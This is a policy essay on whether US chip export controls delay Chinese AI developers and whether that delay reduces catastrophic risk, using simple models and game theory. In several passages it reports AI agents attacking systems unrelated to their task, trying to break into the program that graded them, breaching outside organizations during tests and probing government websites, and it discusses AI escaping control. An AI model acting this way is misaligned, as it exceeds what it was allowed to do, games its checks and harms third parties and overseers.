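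Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on V3.2 said the model had narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models partly because it was trained with less computation. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote much of theirs to research. These statements run against the companies' interest in appearing competitive and against Beijing's preferred message that the controls do not work, although they may partly be excuses for weaker models.

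### A simple model of the delay

Better methods reduce the computing power needed for any given capability, so a rival with too few chips can wait until it needs fewer. Suppose a capability takes *C* operations today, and that this number falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it takes *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ. If restrictions limit the rival to 1/*k* of *C*, it can build the system when

*C* ÷ *g*ᵗ = *C* ÷ *k*, which gives *t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

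The delay in years is:

| Rival's share of the computing power needed | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter (*k* = 4) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| One tenth (*k* = 10) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| One sixteenth (*k* = 16) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| One hundredth (*k* = 100) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

Because of the logarithm, the delay grows slowly as the restrictions tighten. Cutting a rival's share from a tenth to a hundredth removes 90% of its remaining chips but only doubles the delay. The delay depends at least as much on the rate *g*, which nobody knows well.

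The value of 3 comes from the eight-month halving time in the 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) also uses. Halving every eight months gives a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, a year. At five months, the fast end of the study's likely range, the factor is 5.3, so 6 is slightly outside that range. The value of 60 comes from a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher on how little computing power later developers need to match a score that someone else has already reached. These developers can copy methods, buy better data and train on the leader's outputs, so they may need much less computing power than the original developer would if it started again.

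Epoch AI's May data include an example that fits the higher figure. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5's score with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, one-eleventh as many. At *g* = 60, that reduction should have taken about seven months. One pair of models is weak evidence, and some of Kimi's score may come from practice on public tests. Still, cases like this one count against the expectation that controls will hold China back by two years or more.

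IFP's result is between the extremes. ChinaTalk reports that IFP calculated from the 16-fold difference in computing power that Chinese developers should be about 13 months behind. This corresponds to *g* ≈ 13 in the formula above. The observed lag is only about half as long, and IFP attributes the difference of about 6.5 months to distillation. At this rate, gaining 6.5 months is equivalent to having four times as many chips.

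The formula leaves out distillation and the theft of model weights, and it assumes that the rival's supply stays constant. If domestic factories and imports multiply that supply by *h* each year, the delay falls to ln *k* ÷ (ln *g* + ln *h*). With *k* = 10, *g* = 3 and a supply that doubles every year (*h* = 2), the delay is 1.3 years instead of 2.1.

Some omitted factors make the real delay longer. Developers use chips for experiments as well as for the final training run, and a company that can run few experiments will find fewer improvements of its own. Developers also need chips to run the finished model, and one that cannot serve many customers earns less to spend on its next model. A single hacking operation, however, needs few chips. AISI estimated that one long attempt to hack its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and $85 with the older American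 models it used for comparison.

The formula gives the delay from having too few chips for any reason, not just export controls. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably buy fewer chips even without controls. Suppose they have a sixteenth of the American leaders' computing power with controls and would have a quarter without them. The controls then cut their computing power by a factor of four, which delays them by 15 months at *g* = 3, six or seven months at IFP's implied rate, and four months at *g* = 60. The quarter is an assumption, and a different one would change all three results.

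### Whether the controls have worked

Supporters argue that controls take years to have their full effect and that the effect is now visible. Chips last for several years, so Chinese developers could keep using the H800s they had bought legally, and smuggling and rentals made up part of the shortfall. Even Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of mid-2026, may have depended on American hardware. McGuire told CFR that, according to the White House, Moonshot had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is true, the rules had a loophole, and K3 is weak evidence of what a Chinese developer could do without American chips.

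Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and thinks Chinese developers have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with those developers and has campaigned for stricter rules, so its opinion needs independent support. Trade data provide some. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export them, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Enforcement can therefore reduce supply, but the data don't show how many months it delays a model.

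Signs of a wider gap also appeared in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. The best Chinese model now scored 47 and the best American one 65 on the index where Kimi K3 had been three points behind in July. The index had changed its method since then, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. Tom's Hardware thinks the lag could reach nine months if the limits on rentals and distillation both hold.

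Critics answer that scarcity has made Chinese companies more efficient and given them a reason to buy Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened, and that the shortage probably encouraged many of the methods that Chinese developers have since published. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency and practical uses partly because their computing power and capital are limited. Sun's *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to acquire AI capabilities by deepening the dependence that motivates it. The committee, which supports stricter controls, accepts that the controls have "shaped" Chinese progress in building models rather than stopped it.

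The argument that a shortage of chips makes developers more efficient is weaker than it first appears. A company with many chips also wants to use them well, and it can test more ideas. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho's view that there is little reason to expect developers with less computing power to discover improvements faster. Scarcity may lead a company to look for different improvements, such as ways to work around slow connections between chips, but American developers can adopt whatever it publishes and run it on more hardware.

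The argument about domestic chips is stronger, but export controls did not create China's ambition to make its own chips. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and has since put close to $100 billion into it, by CNAS's count. It has also kept out the H200s that Washington approved, so freer American sales might not have changed its plans much. But the controls did change private companies' plans. DeepSeek, which once trained on Nvidia chips, is now adapting its software to Huawei's. Every large customer that switches gives Huawei revenue and helps it find faults, which should make its next chips better.

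Evidence from the next two years could settle part of this dispute. The remote-access rule will also cover existing data centers from February 2027. If the controls are working, Chinese developers' lag on tests they cannot practice for should grow during 2027, especially for companies that depended on rented chips. Companies that had already moved to Huawei would be less affected. If all Chinese developers fell behind at the same rate, the cause would more likely be the new defenses against distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its own defenses have reduced the data copied from its models by 90% to 99%.

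The critics' prediction that Chinese chips will replace American ones would look right if Huawei's output rose well above 2% of American production, with mostly Chinese memory, and a developer used those chips to train a model that was only a few months behind. Chinese companies that pay far more than the world price for smuggled or rented Nvidia chips are short of computing power, whatever officials say. A fall in that premium would suggest that domestic chips had become an adequate replacement.

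### Holding a lead and keeping a capability out of reach

A leading country can stay ahead for as long as it keeps its advantage in computing power. If both countries add chips at the same rate and their methods improve equally fast, the rival stays the same number of months behind, but it still reaches every level of AI capability the leader has passed.

Permanently keeping a rival below a fixed dangerous level is much harder. If a capability requires 10²⁶ operations today and a rival can perform at most 10²⁴, the rival reaches it in about four years at *g* = 3 and in just over one year at *g* = 60. To prevent this, the leading state would have to lower the limit every year as methods improved. After four years at *g* = 3, the limit would be about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which a single H100 could perform in a year, and no export rule can account for every chip in a country of 1.4 billion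 people.

The November 2026 rule has a fixed threshold, so it will weaken in this way unless BIS revises it. The rule allows one data center to perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days without a license. At *g* = 3, after two years of better methods, those operations would achieve as much as about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations do today, roughly the amount that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

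Running a finished model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year. AISI therefore describes the lag as time to prepare, during which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can repair their systems before similar abilities spread without safeguards. That time is already short for some software. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

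## Whether stopping rivals reduces the danger

A state could delay its rivals by a year and still leave the world in more danger than before. It might waste the year, or frighten a rival into starting a war. The safety argument for denial therefore needs five premises:

1. Some developers would build AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.
2. The leading state is more careful than the rivals it holds back.
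3. Restrictions delay those rivals long enough to matter.
4. The leading state spends the extra time on safety.
5. The rivals' reactions do not cancel the gain.

A catastrophe here means the death of millions of people or a lasting loss of human control, caused either by an AI system acting against its makers' wishes or by someone using it as a weapon. A government that only wants to stay ahead militarily can justify its policy without some of these premises, but then it can't claim that the policy makes everyone safer.

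### Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a version of the strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure the chip supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and keep adversaries from getting chips or the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of the plan in the Cairo Review, quotes the plan's aim of "isolating our worst adversaries" until they are better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else.

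Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more urgent case that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks, to give its owner "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He wanted the US government to take charge of building it. He also wanted a large lead for safety, because a project that was a year or two ahead could stop to fix a problem, whereas one only two months ahead would have little room to do so.

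Amodei has since put more weight on caution. In January 2026, according to Semafor, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei 2026). He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believes current models are strong enough, and that "even an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

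The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). If American companies are seven months ahead, they can spend up to seven months on safety before a Chinese company catches up, and tighter restrictions would give them more time. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and was preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote the essay.

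### Whether AI could cause a catastrophe

Amodei's main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

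This is one executive's forecast, and even that much damage would not be a catastrophe as defined above. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argue that human extinction is the likely result if anyone builds superintelligence soon, because nobody knows how to give such a system goals compatible with human survival.

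Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject this view entirely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that a better AI method affects the world only after people have built products with it, tested them and reorganized their work around them. Factories needed nearly 40 years to benefit much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. If powerful AI spreads this slowly, governments will have time to notice and correct problems.

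The Hugging Face attack weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument when applied to AI that acts through computer networks, because the agents did their damage during a company's internal test, before any customer had adopted the model. The argument still works well for jobs, medicine and most of the economy, and it is consistent with the fact that the attack hurt nobody.

A government may reasonably want to reduce the chance of a catastrophe even if it puts that chance at 5%, so supporters of denial don't have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. But the lower the chance, the less the government should risk other harms, such as a conflict with China, to reduce it further.

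### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor would prepare for harm instead of trying to limit who has powerful AI. They call this resilience, a system's capacity to take a shock and keep working. Governments would build early warning systems, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and independent researchers, and help software developers use AI to find flaws in their own products. These measures would help whether a dangerous model came from a Chinese company, a thief or a careless American laboratory.

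In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group export controls, licenses for powerful models and bans on open-weight models together as nonproliferation. They expect such policies to fail because many organizations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to achieve the same effect. They also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. When only a few companies can build the best models, only their own researchers have the access that serious safety work requires.

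Barnett and Scher doubt that defenders can keep up, because some weapons, including biological ones, appear much easier to make than to defend against. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that terrorists can already find information about such weapons online, and that governments should restrict the dangerous materials and equipment they would need. That protection works only as long as the restrictions hold. In cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor expected automated tools for finding flaws to help defenders more than attackers. But defenders who find a flaw first still have to get everyone to install the fix, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has since turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had installed them.

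A government can pursue most of the resilience agenda while restricting chips. Restrictions are more useful if defenders repair their systems during the delay. The two approaches conflict mainly over open-weight models and wide access to powerful AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favor. They acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever existed.

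### Whether the leading state is more careful

American companies had a poor safety record in the summer of 2026. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Amodei says every frontier company should behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

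The United States has no national requirement to test AI, while China requires tests that largely ignore the dangers that worry American officials. It is also unclear whether China is running the reckless race that denying it technology is supposed to slow. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. By contrast, a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the government fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

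To their credit, both companies disclosed what had happened, and OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face attack. Fewer reported breaches at Chinese companies would not prove that those companies were safer. Their models are months behind, so the companies may not have met the same problems yet, and they may disclose less. Some Chinese models have also lacked safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons, as The Cairo Review notes in an article that otherwise opposes the controls. Several leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which they can never recall.

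The evidence supports a modest version of the premise. Several American companies do more than most Chinese ones to look for these dangers, but they do so voluntarily, and their American competitors may choose not to. Chip controls sort developers by country, so they don't distinguish between American companies that look for the dangers and those that don't.

Some supporters call the United States the safer leader because they trust a democracy more than a one-party state to use powerful AI well. This judgment about governments holds only while the democracy's courts, elections and legislature can restrain the people who control the AI.

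### Whether the delay is long enough

In the preceding section's example, chip controls delayed rivals by four to 15 months, depending on how quickly better methods reduce the need for chips. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that such leads are too brief to be worth much. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Gaps in test scores are a poor measure of how many months ahead a country is, but his conclusion that leads are temporary is sound.

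Whether that delay is long enough depends on what the leading state needs to do in that time. Testing a model and repairing its safeguards may take a few months. Amodei wants a year or two, which the controls would provide only if methods improved slowly. Barnett and Scher think learning to build superintelligence safely could take decades, and no export control can delay a country as capable as China for that long. They therefore propose an agreement to stop frontier development everywhere.

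### What a lead does for safety

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects the precautions taken by teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

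A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams compete and nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Each team does best by choosing

*s* = μ ÷ (*n* × *e*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. A larger μ makes skill more important relative to cutting corners, so teams take more precautions.

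Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to cut corners and overtake it is

*s* = lead ÷ *e*

again up to a maximum of 1, where the lead is the difference between their capabilities. For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages 67%, compared with 50% when the teams knew nothing. Information increases the danger in this case because a leader that knows its rival is close takes fewer precautions.

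The second formula supports denial, because a longer lead allows more safety. But denial can reduce safety if it also makes the rival more hostile. In an invented case, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.4 and nothing else changes, safety rises to 0.8. But if they also anger the rival and raise its enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5, lower than before the controls.

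The number of teams matters as well. At least five American companies want to build the most capable AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. If a single Chinese developer competes with them, removing it reduces the number of teams from six to five. The American companies would still be racing one another, and safety would rise by only a fifth under the first formula.

The model leaves out a great deal. Teams choose their safety level once and can't learn from accidents, steal from each other, sign agreements or go to war, and one winner takes everything. Every precaution slows a team down, although in practice some are cheap. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a good set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the $191 million that Google spent on training a Gemini model. Tests have probably become more expensive since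 then, and waiting for the results and fixing the problems they reveal is a bigger burden than running them. But her figures suggest that a leading company could do a lot more testing without losing its place.

### Whether the leader spends its time on safety

After the Hugging Face attack, American companies slowed some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused training again and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had dropped plans to release a new model in October. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its own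 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes give up speed for safety. But they were short and voluntary, and they came in response to things that had already gone wrong. A two-week pause uses only a small part of a seven-month lead. There is no sign that chip controls caused the pauses, though a company with a Chinese competitor only days behind might have been less willing to pause.

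President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the American lead. After meeting Xi in September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He said others wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", and that he meant to keep it that way. Amodei sees the lead as time the country can use to slow down. If the president wants to keep all of it, longer restrictions on China will increase the lead without adding any safety.

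Abiri argues that this is the usual result of thinking about AI as a race. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to beat its rival. Companies that dislike regulation have a reason to encourage this belief, and politicians find it easy to explain. Its supporters treat a small lead as a reason to hurry and a large one as proof that the lack of rules is working.

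Congress could make the premise more secure if a law restricting chip sales also required American developers to spend a fixed part of the lead on testing. The law could, for instance, delay the release of the most capable models until outside evaluators had examined them. None of the leading chip bills does this. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies would at least let others see how the companies spend the time. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with him that "we need to pace the frontier".

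### How rivals' reactions could cancel the gain

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept, for the sake of argument, Aschenbrenner's claim about decisive military advantage and use it to argue against him. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too quickly for any other state to catch up and could defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that expected this would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centers or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear war.

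Better security doesn't remove this danger. It can stop a rival from stealing the project's results and erasing its lead, but the rival may then see force as its only option. Katzke and Futerman add that if AI improved fast enough to overwhelm every other military, its makers would have very little time to learn how to control it.

The Cairo Review describes how this could happen in Taiwan. If Beijing believed that American companies were using TSMC's chips to get close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks), it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider. Rendall and colleagues describe another route to war. Because AI systems are harder to count and compare than missiles, both governments could enter a crisis believing they were stronger.

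Katzke and Futerman think that states could avoid all this, because racing to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their example, two states that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state does better by holding back if it expects the other to do the same, but does better by racing if it expects the other to race. Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever

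10*p* > 1 + *p*, which means *p* > 1/9

With these payoffs, each state needs only a little more than 11% confidence in the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to stop developing superintelligence.

The outcome depends on the payoffs. If a government thinks that winning would be safe and would bring lasting dominance, it may value racing alone at 15 instead of 2. It would then race whatever it expected the other state to do, and promises of restraint would mean little. Katzke and Futerman give a lone winner a low value because they argue that it would probably face war, lose control of its AI or lose its own democracy.

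Supporters of denial can fairly answer that a state can restrict chips without racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman agree that a state can preserve a general technological advantage without such a race. The United States has restricted chips since 2022, and China has responded with mineral controls, domestic chips and negotiation, not military action. Denial could also reduce the pressure to race. Katzke and Futerman imagine a government that sees a 10% chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance of an equally bad outcome if it doesn't, because China might build it first. That government would go ahead, but if restrictions reduced the 20% to 5%, it would wait by the same reasoning.

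This reply works only if the leading state waits and its rivals can see it waiting. If the United States withholds chips from China while American companies build superintelligence as fast as they can, Beijing has good reason to regard both as parts of a single policy.

### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and eventually use them. In the "US National Project", the US government takes control of American AI development, races to superintelligence and holds other countries back. "Light-Touch" leaves AI mostly to private companies, much as the United States does now. "Threat of Sabotage" resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

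| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the judgments of two researchers who favor a halt, not measurements. In the row for the US National Project, they expect that keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states would lower the risk of misuse, but that the other three risks would stay high.

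Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail. China might overtake it, dangerous capabilities might spread anyway, a war might break out, or the technology might stop improving. The AI might also escape control, fail to overcome nuclear deterrence, or be used to seize power at home. Even if each failure is unlikely, the combined risk can be large. To take an invented figure, if the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each failure, and the failures were independent, its chance of avoiding all seven would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

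Barnett and Scher do not oppose export controls or better security for model weights, but they object to using the resulting lead to race to build powerful AI. They think both measures would also help enforce a halt, because a country that wants to stop dangerous AI work everywhere has to know where the chips are.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Arithmetic can show how the premises depend on one another. Let *P* be the chance that the leading state is the first to build a system capable of causing a catastrophe, so the rival is first with probability 1 − *P*. Let *a* be the chance that the leader's system causes a catastrophe if the leader is first, and *b* the same chance for the rival. Let *w* be the additional risk that denial leads to a catastrophic war. For small risks, the total is approximately

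*P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b* + *w*

Every number in the table is invented.

| Case | Leader builds first | Rival builds first | Added war risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 0.7 × 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.20 | 0 | 13.0% |
| Denial, and the leader becomes safer | 0.9 × 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.25 | 0.02 | 11.7% |
| Denial, and the leader stays the same | 0.9 × 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.25 | 0.02 | 13.5% |

Without denial, the rival has a 30% chance of being first, and its risk is 20%, twice the leader's. Denial reduces that chance to 10%, but the rival hurries to catch up, which raises its risk to 25%. If the leader uses the extra time well, its own risk falls from 10% to 8% and the total risk falls by 1.3 percentage points. If it doesn't, the total risk is higher than without denial, even though the restrictions worked as planned.

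With these numbers, denial helps only if the leader reduces its own risk below about 9.4%. Even if the leader reduces it to 8%, an added war risk above 3.3% would cancel the benefit.

Other premises matter just as much. If the rival starts out as careful as the leader, with a risk of 10% that rises to 15% when it hurries, the total risk is 10% without denial and 10.7% with it, even when the leader becomes safer. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right and all the AI risks in the table are ten times too high, but governments still fear a decisive advantage enough to fight over it, the total is 1.3% without denial and about 3% with it. Most of that 3% comes from the war risk that denial created.

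Nobody can estimate these quantities well enough to settle whether denial reduces the danger. But the leading state directly controls one of them, its own level of risk, and in the first two cases with denial, whether the policy helps depends only on that level.

### Concentrated power

Some objections remain even if all five premises hold. Suppose denial works, the leader builds a safe superintelligence and nobody goes to war. A few people in one company or government would then control the most powerful technology. Katzke and Futerman point out that an advantage over every foreign army is also an advantage over the leader's own citizens, courts and legislature. That advantage would make a coup much easier. A project that works quickly and secretly to beat a rival would also give the public little chance to object. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Altman considers excessive concentration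 of power one of the two main risks of AI, along with loss of control.

Supporters can reply that a rival's victory would also concentrate power, probably under a government with fewer checks. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable to one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States remained a liberal democracy. Stopping rivals also doesn't require a single national project. Several companies could share the lead while courts and outside evaluators watch them, though large companies may shape the rules in their own favor. Developers could also train an AI to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. Whoever controls the training could remove that refusal, so more than one institution would have to oversee the training.

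Barnett and Scher warn that even a global halt could support an authoritarian government, because enforcing it would require central control of computing power. They therefore rate that danger as medium in their preferred scenario.

### Fairness to excluded states

People in an excluded country share the danger if the leading country's AI goes wrong, but they have no say in how carefully that country builds it. Chinese officials and newspapers describe this exclusion as an attempt to hold China back. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes a *Global Times* article that accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Countries that aren't rivals have a similar complaint. Kumari observes that if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race, everyone else may have less influence over the rules.

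One answer is that a danger to everyone can justify unequal rules. Most countries accepted the unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they preferred those terms to a world with many more nuclear powers. But those countries chose to join and received something in return. The United States alone decides who may buy advanced chips, and its own developers accept no binding limits in exchange.

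A certification system like the one Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed would be fairer, as long as the leading state also had to qualify. China might still refuse inspections, but a careful developer in India or Brazil would not lose access because of a contest between two other countries. States harmed by exclusion can reasonably ask for evidence of Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that democracies should keep enough AI capability to defend themselves, but still finds that claim "more asserted than demonstrated".

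### Lost benefits

Keeping powerful AI from rivals also denies them its benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to 10 years. If he is right, slowing AI in China would delay cures there, a harm he rarely mentions. About 11 million people die in China each year. If better AI could prevent 1% of those deaths (an invented figure), a one-year delay would mean about 110,000 more deaths. The Cairo Review is right that American policy documents seldom weigh this kind of loss. It also estimates that the controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which would have paid for research.

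Supporters can answer that patients don't need their own country to train a frontier model. A drug discovered with AI in Boston can treat people in Chengdu, and many medical models need far fewer chips than a leading general model. The leading state could sell such results, or supervised access to its models, while withholding the means to build rival models. It has organized little of this. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and the November 2026 rule on rented computing power exempts recommender systems but not medical research.
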